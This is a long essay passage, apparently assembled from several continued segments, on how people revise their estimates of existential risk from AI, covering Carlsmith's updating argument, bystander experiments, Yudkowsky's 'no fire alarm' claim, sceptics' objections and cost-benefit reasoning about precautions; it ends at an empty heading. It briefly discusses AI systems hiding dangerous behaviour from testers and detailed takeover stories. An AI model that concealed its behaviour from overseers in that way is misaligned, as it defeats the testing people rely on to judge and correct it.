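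A sceptic about AI might think that human-level AI will probably arrive, that it will probably be safe, and that they won't learn much about its safety until it is here. Each year of progress would then make them somewhat more worried, until the AI arrived and turned out to be harmless. But the estimate of the person in the boat can rise only from 8% to 10%. If they don't see the sign and jump to 50%, they have reacted to something other than its absence. Under Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, his estimate could similarly rise only from 5% to 8% once the systems arrived, yet it passed 10% within about a year.

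The waterfall argument also fails if the person can hear the water, because it requires the evidence about danger to come later than the evidence about whether the waterfall exists. But AI developers can test today's systems for deception and attempts to gain power, and the results should already move a sceptic's estimate up or down. The size of the change depends on how closely today's systems resemble the ones that would be dangerous.

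People who expect catastrophe have to count reassuring evidence too. In 2018, Carlsmith overheard one of them say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern "but only a priori arguments for comfort". Yudkowsky's essay opens with an extreme version of this error. In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee described witch trials in which both a woman's fear and her lack of fear counted as proof of guilt. If catching an AI deceiving its testers would make someone more worried, then finding no deception has to make them less worried, at least slightly.

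A year without a clear warning incident can be only very slightly reassuring. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI systems are dangerous. They put the chance of a clear warning incident this year at 20% if the systems are dangerous, because such systems would mostly hide their dangerous behaviour, and at 2% if they are not. An incident would raise their credence in danger to 81%, and a quiet year would lower it only to 26%. Carlsmith's 2021 report gives a reason to expect a small drop, since more capable systems should be better at telling which behaviour people will detect. Someone who relies on that argument still can't count the quiet year as evidence of danger.

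### How people revise their beliefs in practice

Economists can test whether people follow the rule without knowing what those people should have believed. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is a person's credence. This is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a consistent reasoner, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If someone keeps changing their mind by large amounts without becoming more certain, they are probably overreacting to what they hear.

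Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than they should have. Ordinary workers may do much worse. Brown and Chan's *How Much Can I Make?* (2025) used a nationally representative survey and found that people's expectations about wages moved about five times as much as the fall in their uncertainty warranted.

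These results don't show that people make Carlsmith's mistake. The test mainly detects beliefs that swing towards 50% too often, and Augenblick and Rabin say other tests are better at detecting a steady drift in one direction. If anything, the results suggest instead that people's alarm at GPT-4 was an overreaction.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A new model that is about as good as the trend predicted is weak evidence for anyone who knew the trend, so people may overreact to it. A lasting change in the trend would be stronger evidence, and people might react too little to it. So a person whose estimate jumps from 18% to 50% could have started too low, ended too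 high, or both.

### Whether later fear deserves trust

Carlsmith's remedy is for people to raise today's estimate to allow for the fear they expect to feel. This makes sense only if that fear will be a better guide than their present calm. He considers someone with a flying phobia who knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on board. That person shouldn't raise their estimate before the flight. Conservation of expected evidence applies to people who expect to respond to evidence correctly. Someone who expects to panic can consistently say 18% today and predict that they will say 50% later, provided they also think the later figure will be wrong.

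Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self about AI, who will have seen more evidence. He also thinks that being close to something helps people understand it. A journalist may have the accurate casualty count, but Carlsmith would trust a soldier at the front to know what a casualty means. This is a better argument about how bad a catastrophe would be than about how likely it is, because the journalist still has the better figures. Closeness could improve a person's probability estimate if they had underrated superintelligence by picturing it as a slightly better chatbot. In that case, what they learned about its abilities should change their estimate, and the strength of their fear is not additional evidence.

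One of Carlsmith's own examples suggests that reactions to seeing something first-hand can be poor evidence. In April 2023 he saw a paper in which researchers had put 25 AI characters into a world like the computer game *The Sims*, where they held a Valentine's Day party. A picture from the paper made him feel more inclined to believe that he lives in a computer simulation. But he had already thought it very likely that he would see something like this, and a friend had predicted it to him months earlier. He wondered whether the only important difference from older games was that the characters were cute and human-like. Carlsmith tells the story to show that his gut feelings had lagged behind his beliefs, but it also shows that a charming picture could change those feelings even though it gave him almost no new information.

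A nervous flyer can check whether the fear is justified by looking up how often planes crash, but there are no such figures for AI catastrophes. A partial substitute is to check whether the models that alarmed a person in the past went on to do what that person feared. Carlsmith also wants to defer to his later reactions whether they are more or less fearful. If he meets a very advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he will take that as evidence that he worries too much now. Later calm can also mislead, because people quickly get used to what AI can do.

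His 2021 report gives another reason to be cautious about his growing concern. He talked about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, most of whom were already worried about it. He expected this to distort his thinking in ways that would be hard to correct. Their influence could explain some of the rise from 5% to more than 10%.

### The limits of precise numbers

The 1/k bound is hard to apply to very small probabilities, because few people have a considered opinion about them. Carlsmith imagines someone being pressed for the probability that the next US president will be a potato. They say one in 10<sup>50</sup>, then change it to one in 10<sup>40</sup>. Their estimate has grown ten-billion-fold, which should almost never happen under the bound. But they have learned nothing new and were only making up numbers.

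Some tiny estimates of AI risk may be like this. Thorstad later called his own figure "too generous", and he doubts that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense. If he is right about the method, critics can't use the bound to show that he should have expected to change his mind, and nobody can cite one in five million as a reason to feel safe.

People's estimates also change from day to day. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others he can hardly remember the argument for worry. Augenblick and Rabin's result shows how unusual large swings should be. If someone starts at 10% and eventually learns the answer, the squared changes in their estimate should add up to 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, on average. Each swing between 10% and 50% adds 0.4², or 0.16. Ten swings add 1.6, a total that a consistent reasoner would reach less than 6% of the time. Grace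 suggests a more forgiving explanation, that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once and answer from whichever part they are thinking about. On that view, someone's average over many days is a better measure of what they believe than their answer on any one day.

Carlsmith's last caution is that people who find they have broken the rule should not keep their new estimate close to the old one. Suppose someone who once gave 0.00002% now thinks, after looking at the evidence, that 20% is right. By the bound, they should have given themselves at most a one in a million chance of ever reaching 20%. Their old estimate was probably just wrong, and settling on a lower number to stay closer to it would only preserve the error. Carlsmith applies this to his own move from 5% in 2021 to more than 10% later. New evidence may justify the change, but he thinks he may simply have been wrong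 in 2021, and that it is best to say "oops" and correct the number. He suspects that people fail to do this mostly because of embarrassment, group loyalty and concern for status, and much less because of loyalty to their earlier probabilities.

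## How other people's calm and unwelcome conclusions delay concern

Carlsmith suspected that talking mostly to people who feared AI had made him more fearful. Other people's calm can spread too, as the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found in an experiment published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then released white smoke through a vent in the wall. They watched through a one-way mirror as the smoke filled the room, according to a textbook chapter hosted by CNM, a community college in New Mexico.

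Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Of the ten who each sat with two actors told to ignore it, only one did, and the gap is too large to put down to luck. In a third version, all three people in the room were real participants. In five of the eight groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each person had behaved as people did alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), rather than the actual 38%.

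The people who stayed in the room said afterwards that they had decided there was no fire. *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021) quotes the psychologists' list of their other explanations, which included steam, air-conditioning vapour and a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all of those who stayed said they had paid little or no attention to the others in the room. So someone who feels relaxed about AI can't rule out the influence of other people's calm just because they didn't notice it.

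### How calm spreads

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person stays calm because the others look calm, although many are privately worried. When people notice a sign that could be harmless, such as smoke, each is unsure and doesn't want to look panicky, so they keep a straight face while glancing at the others. Since everyone does this, each person sees calm faces, concludes that the others have judged the smoke harmless, and worries less.

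Treating a calm face as an independent opinion is a mistake. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of a fire, and that people are twice as likely to look calm if there isn't one. Seeing two calm faces would then lower their estimate to about 6%. But if people hide their worry and look calm whether or not there is a fire, their calm isn't evidence, and the estimate should stay at 20%.

Yudkowsky's main explanation is the fear of looking foolish. Darley and Latané preferred a slightly different one, that people who see others relaxed don't interpret the smoke as dangerous at all. Neither explanation easily fits another of their experiments, in which people heard someone having a seizure in another room. Those who thought they were the only listener were much more likely to help, and on average took less than a third as long to react. But the listeners couldn't see one another, so they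 couldn't have misread others' calm expressions or been embarrassed in front of them.

FORRT's open textbook chapter *Bystander Effect* gives psychologists' other explanation, diffusion of responsibility, in which people in groups do less because they assume someone else will act. Someone could likewise think AI is very dangerous but do nothing because they assume governments or specialists are dealing with it.

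### What later research changed

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a real effect but much smaller than the smoke experiment suggests. The reduction was smaller when the other bystanders were real participants rather than passive actors, so the smoke experiment's famous 10% figure comes from a set-up that makes the effect look large.

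The presence of others also reduced helping by less in dangerous emergencies. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, which the British Psychological Society reported, people saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of people who were alone went to help, against 6% of those with company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and his co-authors think people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, so they depend less on other people's reactions.

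In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of public conflicts in three countries. Bystanders intervened in nine out of ten incidents, according to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*. This doesn't contradict the laboratory findings, because a crowd gives many people the chance to step in. If each of ten bystanders independently has a 20% chance of helping, there is an 89% chance that at least one will.

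These findings make pluralistic ignorance most plausible for dangers that are hard to recognise, such as AI. But the experiments put strangers together for a few minutes, whereas people have argued about AI for decades and can read what others think. The smoke experiment shows that other people's calm can suppress concern, but not how much of the calm about AI arises this way.

### The missing fire alarm

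In 2017 Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment to argue that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. He pointed out that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, and that he couldn't remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. Yet people who sit through smoke will leave for an alarm. He concluded that the alarm works by creating common knowledge that it is acceptable to leave. Everyone knows this and knows that everyone else knows it, so nobody has to risk looking foolish.

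He predicted that no event short of AGI itself would do this for AI, because any earlier sign would be open to dispute. When a computer beat the world chess champion, for example, people could conclude that chess had been easier than they thought. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often don't see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903.

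Leading AI scientists had also said they would believe AGI was near only once they saw how to build it with their current tools, stopped finding their own work difficult, or were impressed by how clever an AI seemed in conversation. Yudkowsky thought AGI would more or less have arrived by the time any of this happened.

Yudkowsky suspected that much of the confidence he heard was for show. At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. They suggested a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The Winograd forecast, though hesitant, was correct for the two years it covered.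 Programs passed 90% later in 2019. The silence is weaker evidence of false confidence than Yudkowsky thought, because a person can know that a goal is distant without knowing which steps towards it will come first.

Yudkowsky also offered a test for people who say they are too uncertain to act. The test is to imagine that everyone on Earth shared their estimate of when AGI will arrive and agreed on what to do. If acting would then feel much easier, uncertainty about the date isn't their real reason for hesitating.

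### Whether alarms work that way

Grace doubts that real fire alarms do what Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed put even though an alarm also sounded. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. In 1979, a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals.

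Controlled studies support her in part. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (Kinateder and Warren, 2016), 150 people each heard a fire alarm while doing a task. They were less likely to leave if someone beside them ignored it, and more likely if that person left. The other person should hardly have mattered if the alarm alone had made leaving acceptable. *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition* describes a trial in which passengers on a bus in a tunnel saw smoke and heard a siren, but none got up until a recorded voice told them to leave. However, the siren had been sounding for only 14 seconds by then, and the passengers knew they were in an evacuation experiment.

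Grace thinks alarms mostly help by waking people up, giving them an order from someone in authority, or giving them something to point to other than their own judgment. AI already provides evidence people can point to. In 2021, a worried person could ask "have you seen GPT-3?" instead of relying only on their own judgment.

She also thinks concern normally builds without an alarm. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says yes, and someone gets up to look. The first person to leave makes leaving less embarrassing for the next. In her account, concern about recombinant DNA began with a few scientists, grew this way, and eventually led to a conference on its safety, despite opposition from colleagues until the end. So people need not abandon their own judgment and act at once just because AI has no alarm, though she advises them to allow for a bias towards inaction.

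Grace also objects that the group may be right. Three people have more information than one, and people on their own may worry too much. The smoke experiments can't settle this, because the smoke was never dangerous. She even doubts that fear is what embarrasses people. She thinks she would find it about as hard to leave a silent room if hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window. If she is right, people hesitate to break with the group in any direction, which could delay or exaggerate concern about AI depending on what their group already thinks.

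### What happened after 2017

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it impressed many people in conversation. This met one of the scientists' three criteria, though AGI had not arrived. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

Yudkowsky had predicted that heads of major research groups would still be publishing articles against such fears when AGI was almost complete, and that any general panic would start with a Hollywood film and focus on trivial dangers. Some prominent researchers did keep publishing such articles. But the wave of concern in 2023 followed a real advance in AI, and the signatories warned of extinction.

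His central prediction has held up better, because no event has produced agreement. The median expert on the LEAP panel still expects AGI about two decades later than Lifland and colleagues do. People can now defend either view without embarrassment.

Public attention to the risk from AI surged again in September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, publicly urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies.

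These events fit Grace's picture of a few people going first. She had suggested that a warning from someone like Stephen Hawking works more like a fire alarm than a technical milestone does, because another person has taken responsibility for judging the danger. But OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in the same month that Coxon resigned, so it is hard to tell how much of the attention each drew.

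The prediction was also unlikely to fail, because almost no risk has ever produced universal agreement, and Grace could not think of a clear case. Yudkowsky's more practical claim was that people would remain afraid to talk about AGI as imminent until very near the end. That fear has weakened a great deal, and most Americans now tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. He was wrong about this if AGI is still many years away, but if it arrives in 2027, the fear will have weakened only a few years beforehand, which is closer to what he expected.

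### Disbelief after a disaster has begun

Even a disaster may not convince people at first. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite the *Titanic* and Chernobyl as cases where people still did not believe a disaster was happening after it had begun.

The *Titanic* hit an iceberg at 11.40 p.m. on 14 April 1912. The first lifeboat left about an hour later with 28 people, though it was built for 65. The boats had room for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people on board, but only a little over 700 survived. Many passengers refused to get in. The ship was warm and brightly lit, and the alternative was a long drop in a small boat to a freezing sea.

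Disbelief explains only some of the empty seats in the Titanic's lifeboats. The captain soon learned from the ship's designer that the ship would sink within an hour or two, but the crew never sounded a general alarm. Some officers also feared that full boats would buckle as they were lowered. So the passengers were calm partly because the officers didn't tell them all they knew, whereas in pluralistic ignorance nobody knows.

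At Chernobyl, a reactor exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. For hours, managers acted as if it were intact, and workers pumped water towards a core that had been destroyed. The available radiation meters could not show more than 3.6 roentgens an hour. The plant's director reported that figure to his superiors, although his head of civil defence, who had a better meter, had warned him that levels were far higher. The evacuation of Pripyat, the nearest town, began about 36 hours after the explosion.

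Some of this was sincere disbelief. The operators thought an explosion was impossible because Soviet authorities had not told them about a known flaw in the shutdown system. But a Soviet manager who reported a destroyed reactor could also expect to lose his career, and the record makes it hard to tell who was deceived and who was hiding what he knew. Like the stories about Rutherford and Leahy, these cases are famous because of how they ended. They still show that early evidence of a disaster can be ambiguous, and that the people who understand it best may have reasons to keep quiet.

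### Conclusions people would rather not reach

Nielsen lists several reasons people dismiss the risk from superintelligence. Scenarios of mass death are unpleasant, so people don't want to think about them or believe them. The scenarios also sound strange, and few people have the expertise to judge them. AI will probably bring new medicines and materials soon, so people who warn about it will keep looking wrong and will seem to be holding back progress. Siding with the optimists is more pleasant, and it can bring money and status to people who invest or work in AI.

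Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people's wishes affect what they conclude. Nielsen's account rests on his own observations and conversations, and he doesn't measure how common any of these motives is. He rejects the crudest explanation, that sceptics just want to get rich, arguing that they have an even stronger interest in staying alive. That doesn't settle the question, because one investor's opinion has almost no effect on whether humanity survives but can have a large effect on the investor's income. An investor may therefore lose nothing personally by holding a comfortable but mistaken view.

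Yudkowsky notes that paying people for accurate answers in experiments reduces overconfidence and political bias, though it doesn't eliminate either. This is general evidence that some of what people say they believe depends on what a mistake costs them, but nobody can run the same test on beliefs about extinction.

The evidence about AI in particular is mixed. Most of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment had reputations that depend on accuracy, and they spent weeks discussing the scenarios that people supposedly avoid, so neither money nor squeamishness explains their low estimates well. The company heads who signed the 2023 statement did so despite having more money at stake in AI than almost anyone. A cynic could say they signed because talk of extinction makes their products sound powerful, but if the same motive can lead people either to dismiss the risk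 or to announce it, it can't explain why they differ.

Believers have incentives as well. Nielsen says many people who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, earn enormous sums for enjoyable technical work while their friends think they are helping to save the world. He thinks AI companies encourage the belief that alignment work matters most because this work also makes their products more attractive.

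Other believers have given up a great deal. The co-founder of an AI company told Nielsen, in effect, that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warns of doom to get rich and famous on the speaking circuit. Nielsen answers that Hinton passed up a chance at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in shares, while speaking might earn him hundreds of thousands. This is good evidence that Hinton is sincere, though he could still be wrong.

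Social pressure can also push towards concern. When Grace polled her Twitter followers, a smaller but still sizeable share said they more often feared being judged for taking too little precaution than for taking too much. Someone who has doubts about AI risk, but whose friends and colleagues nearly all expect catastrophe, may keep quiet for the same reason the students stayed in their seats.

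## When waiting for evidence is reasonable

Some people resist arguments about superintelligence because clever arguments have fooled them before. When Scott Alexander was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history, and thought it obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the replies to them. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, who were almost as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted one another about, for example, whether Noah's Flood was a memory of the fall of Atlantis or of a change in the Earth's orbit. He decided that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and would believe the professors.

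In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on Slate Star Codex, Alexander uses probability theory to argue that people who find false theories as convincing as true ones should keep their prior beliefs, because being convinced is no evidence that a theory is true. A slightly better judge might find 90% of true theories and 60% of false ones convincing. Being convinced should then multiply the odds that a theory is true by 1.5, which raises a 1% probability to only about 1.5%.

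He doesn't recommend the habit for everything. He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and resists arguments mainly in fields he knows little about where deceptive arguments are notoriously common. He also thinks that people who never learn to resist arguments are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong.

Newcomers and experts responded differently to arguments about AI risk in a survey at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) asked people for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Between the two rounds of answers, Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens extinction, and Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments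 for another 35. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

Alexander's account would explain this, but so would the simpler possibility that the newcomers were hearing good arguments for the first time and the experts already knew them. A second evening with an equally able sceptic would help to tell the two explanations apart. If the newcomers moved down as readily as they had moved up, their reactions would be weak evidence about AI.

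Someone who defers to experts on AI, as Alexander did on ancient history, won't put the risk from AI near zero. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the average was 16.2%.

### What the sceptics claimed, and what happened

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, applies Alexander's lesson to AI. Cegłowski imagines visitors in strange robes who make an ironclad case that a UFO will arrive in two years. Anyone who considers only their argument will believe them, but they also live in a remote compound and speak in unison, which is good reason to suspect a cult. He thinks people worried about superintelligence show similar signs, including urgency, promises of immortality and requests for money.

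Cegłowski also objected to the idea itself. He said a very intelligent machine might not try to improve itself, and gave the example of his roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. He also argued that intelligence depends on a whole civilisation, so Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip on a desert island. Neither objection has been clearly tested, though today's AI systems aren't cut off from civilisation, because they learn from human writing and can use human tools.

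Later events have counted against two of his other claims. He expected an AI to need a long childhood among people, perhaps lasting decades, but a decade after his talk AI had solved two Millennium problems without such a childhood. He also said that the only way to improve a trained neural network is to retrain it on more data. The inner workings of networks are still hard to understand, but AI now speeds up AI research in other ways, such as by writing code. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is evidence that AI can help to improve AI, but not evidence of the runaway process he mocked, since people still direct much of the work.

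In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport complained that Yudkowsky had spent an interview explaining why superintelligence would be dangerous without explaining how anyone would build it. He compared this to lecturing on fences for cloned Tyrannosaurs without being able to say how to clone one. He also wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations reliably. METR's latest time horizons show that this is no longer true, though AI does much worse on messier work.

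In the comments, a safety researcher replied to the Tyrannosaurus comparison that a lecture on fences would make sense if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning one and founders of the field warned that success might kill everyone. The researcher agreed with Newport that language models would not lead to superintelligence, but still saw about a 50% chance that it would arrive within 20 years. Newport was right to ask for a route to superintelligence, though. Lifland and colleagues now describe one, in which AI automates AI research, in enough detail for people to check it year by year.

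Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a case that depends much less on what AI can do. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and a later guide to it compare AI to electricity. A company first has to turn a new ability into a product, then people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage takes time, however capable the AI is. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

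They therefore say that neither a new breakthrough nor a disappointing product should change anyone's confidence in their view. By that reasoning, the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't count against them. This is fair, because a proof can appear in 88 hours without changing how hospitals or courts work. But their view then needs a test other than breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor offered two tests of their view. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The first prediction is now in doubt, because AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. It may still hold if read strictly, since they were thinking especially of teams of people with simple software tools. Adoption also looks faster than many expected, judging by how much AI companies'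 revenue exceeded the forecasts in Epoch AI's survey. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025", which anyone will soon be able to check.

Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument is stronger about benefits than about harm. A hospital needs approval and trained staff before it can use AI, but someone who wants to make a virus doesn't have to wait for institutions to adapt. They address such dangers separately, arguing that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. They acknowledge that a person can accept their economic argument and reject this one.

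### How much weight a simple model can bear

Nielsen thinks well-informed people disagree about existential risk mainly because they need different amounts of evidence to be convinced. The case for concern relies on toy models, which leave out most details. One example is the comparison of humans facing superintelligence to chimpanzees facing humans. Some people think such models are enough to justify deep concern, while others want direct proof.

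He compares this to an early dispute about climate change. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 5 or 6°C. A few years later the physicist Knut Ångström concluded from laboratory measurements that the gas already absorbed nearly all the heat it could, so adding more would cause little further warming. Both were serious scientists working with simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and scientists reached the modern consensus in the 1980s and 1990s.

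Arrhenius was right that adding carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but a layperson in 1901 had no good way to know that. Suspending judgment was reasonable, and it did little harm at first because the world was burning far less fuel than it does now. We would draw the opposite lesson from this story if Ångström had been right, and many simple models that turned out wrong are now forgotten.

Waiting for evidence is also riskier with superintelligence, which may be harder to predict than the atmosphere. The atmosphere follows known physical laws, so better measurements could eventually settle the matter. Nielsen points out that a superintelligence might do something decisive that people can't predict, because it would be far more capable than they are. Someone who refuses to worry until there is a detailed, tested model of superintelligence may not get one until a superintelligence exists.

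### When high stakes lower the bar

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He was replying to an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present risks. Some institutions already consider how bad each kind of mistake would be. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is worse, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

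A precaution that would remove a risk entirely is worth taking if

probability × loss > cost

which means that the probability has to exceed the cost divided by the loss. Suppose that delaying a space shuttle launch costs $1 million and that losing the shuttle and its crew would be as bad as losing $3 billion. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 3,000. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, which makes the expected loss $30,000 and favours launching. Engineers at the agency put the risk at about 1 in 100, which makes it $30 million and favours waiting.

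For AI, imagine a precaution that costs $100 billion and would reduce the chance of existential catastrophe by a tenth. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the value of the precaution depends on whose estimate is right:

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (median concerned participant in the 2023 experiment) | 160 million | $625 |
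| 0.12% (median sceptic in the same experiment) | 960,000 | about $104,000 |
| 1 in 5 million (David Thorstad) | 160 | $625 million |

The first two groups could support the same precaution even though their estimates differ more than a hundredfold, because rich countries routinely spend more than $104,000 to save a life. At Thorstad's figure, the precaution would be a very poor use of money.

The table leaves out any harm the precaution does. About 60 million people die each year. If new medicines would prevent 2% of those deaths and the precaution delayed them by one year, 1.2 million more people would die. That is more than the precaution would save by the sceptics' estimate, but a tiny fraction of the number it would save by the concerned group's estimate. So people who agree that high stakes justify acting on weaker evidence can still disagree about whether to slow AI down.

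The rule fails when people make up the probability. Suppose a stranger asks for $10 and promises to save a million lives by magic. Someone who puts the chance at one in a trillion refuses, because paying would amount to spending $10 million per life. The stranger then promises to save a trillion lives. If the probability stays the same, the $10 would now save one life on average, which is a bargain, although the stranger has offered no new evidence. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's Mugging. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against this reasoning or met anyone who lives by it.

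One answer is that an unsupported promise becomes less likely to be true as it gets bigger. Another is that paying might just as easily cause a trillion deaths, and nobody can tell which of the two tiny chances is larger. In either case, the stranger can't make up for a lack of evidence by naming a bigger number.

Cegłowski says the hallmark of AI alarmism is multiplying enormous numbers by tiny probabilities, and he quotes Bostrom imagining enough future happiness to fill the Earth's oceans with tears of joy. He has a point about arguments that rely on trillions of future lives to make up for a minute chance of affecting them. But the table covers only people alive today, and people insure against many risks of 0.12% or less.

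Price comes closer to the mugger's mistake when he suggests how small a risk should concern us. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights and treats this as a crude upper limit on acceptable extinction risk from AI. Airlines can measure such a rate because they make about 100,000 flights a day. Nobody can show that an unprecedented danger is less likely than one in ten million, so by that standard people could never dismiss any imagined catastrophe. Where ignorance is the main problem, CSET suggests giving two figures, one for how far the evidence supports a claim and one for how far it leaves the claim open. If those figures were zero and 0.12%, the precaution in the table might save 960,000 lives or none, and we couldn't use the formula to decide whether to buy it.

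Taking a danger seriously can take little effort, and it doesn't require believing the danger is real. Before the first atomic test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicists did the calculation, found a satisfactory margin of safety, and went ahead. They could be confident because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, but someone who is undecided about AI can still support research that would make one possible.

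### Biases that favour belief

People can also fear AI more than their own estimate of the danger warrants. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) describes being captivated by the idea that a superintelligent machine would arrive suddenly and gain complete power over humanity. If asked, he would have put the chance well below 50%. Yet other possibilities, such as slow progress or machines that people control, felt much less real to him, and he didn't want them to be true. Even a funny video of a dog barking at its reflection made him think how helpless humans might become.

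He suggests several reasons. He liked science fiction, prized intelligence, first met the idea in a very engaging blog post, and knew that famous people were worried. His later calm wasn't purely a response to evidence either. It came partly from doing research that made him imagine other futures in detail, but that research also gave him a reason to hope for those futures, because he thought he could contribute more in them. An article in *The Economist* also helped, although he disagreed with most of its arguments.

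A detailed story can also seem more likely than a simple one, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In a 1982 experiment that Yudkowsky described in his 2006 chapter, one group of professional forecasters judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher probability, even though the second scenario can only happen if the first does too.

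Adding detail to an account of an AI takeover can make it easier to imagine, but each added step makes it less likely to happen exactly as told. If an account has five steps that are each 80% likely, given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is only 33%. A particular takeover story can therefore be very unlikely even if some kind of takeover is not.

Reassuring predictions also depend on a series of steps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment noticed that the concerned group began its own summary of its position by saying that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics left this out when they summarised the concerned group's view. Each side can treat its own expectation as the default and the other's as a chain of unlikely events, so counting steps won't settle the argument until people agree on what happens if nobody intervenes.

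### Why explaining a belief doesn't refute it

Critics on both sides often explain why their opponents believe what they do. Newport thinks people who had spent years on a hypothetical danger seized on ChatGPT as proof that they had been right, and came to see themselves as potential saviours of humanity. In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic of Narayanan and Kapoor suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people, the critic included, would like it to be true. Both explanations are plausible, but they could be correct whether or not superintelligence is coming.

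A psychological explanation can show that someone's belief is poor evidence. Suppose a person put the risk from superintelligence at 5%, then raised it to 10% because a famous scientist was worried. If they learn that the scientist would have worried whatever the facts were, they should go back to 5%, but no lower, because they haven't learned anything that counts against the danger. If the scientist had also given an argument, they would still need to find a flaw in it before rejecting it.

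Motives matter most when people can't check the argument, and much less when there is something to examine. Cegłowski was therefore right to be wary of the visitors in robes. The day before the Challenger launch, a NASA official told the engineers who wanted a delay that he was "appalled" by their recommendation. The engineers' motives and manners had no effect on how the rubber seals behaved in the cold. Price advises institutions to ignore attacks on the character of people who raise an alarm, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice.

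### What structured debates found

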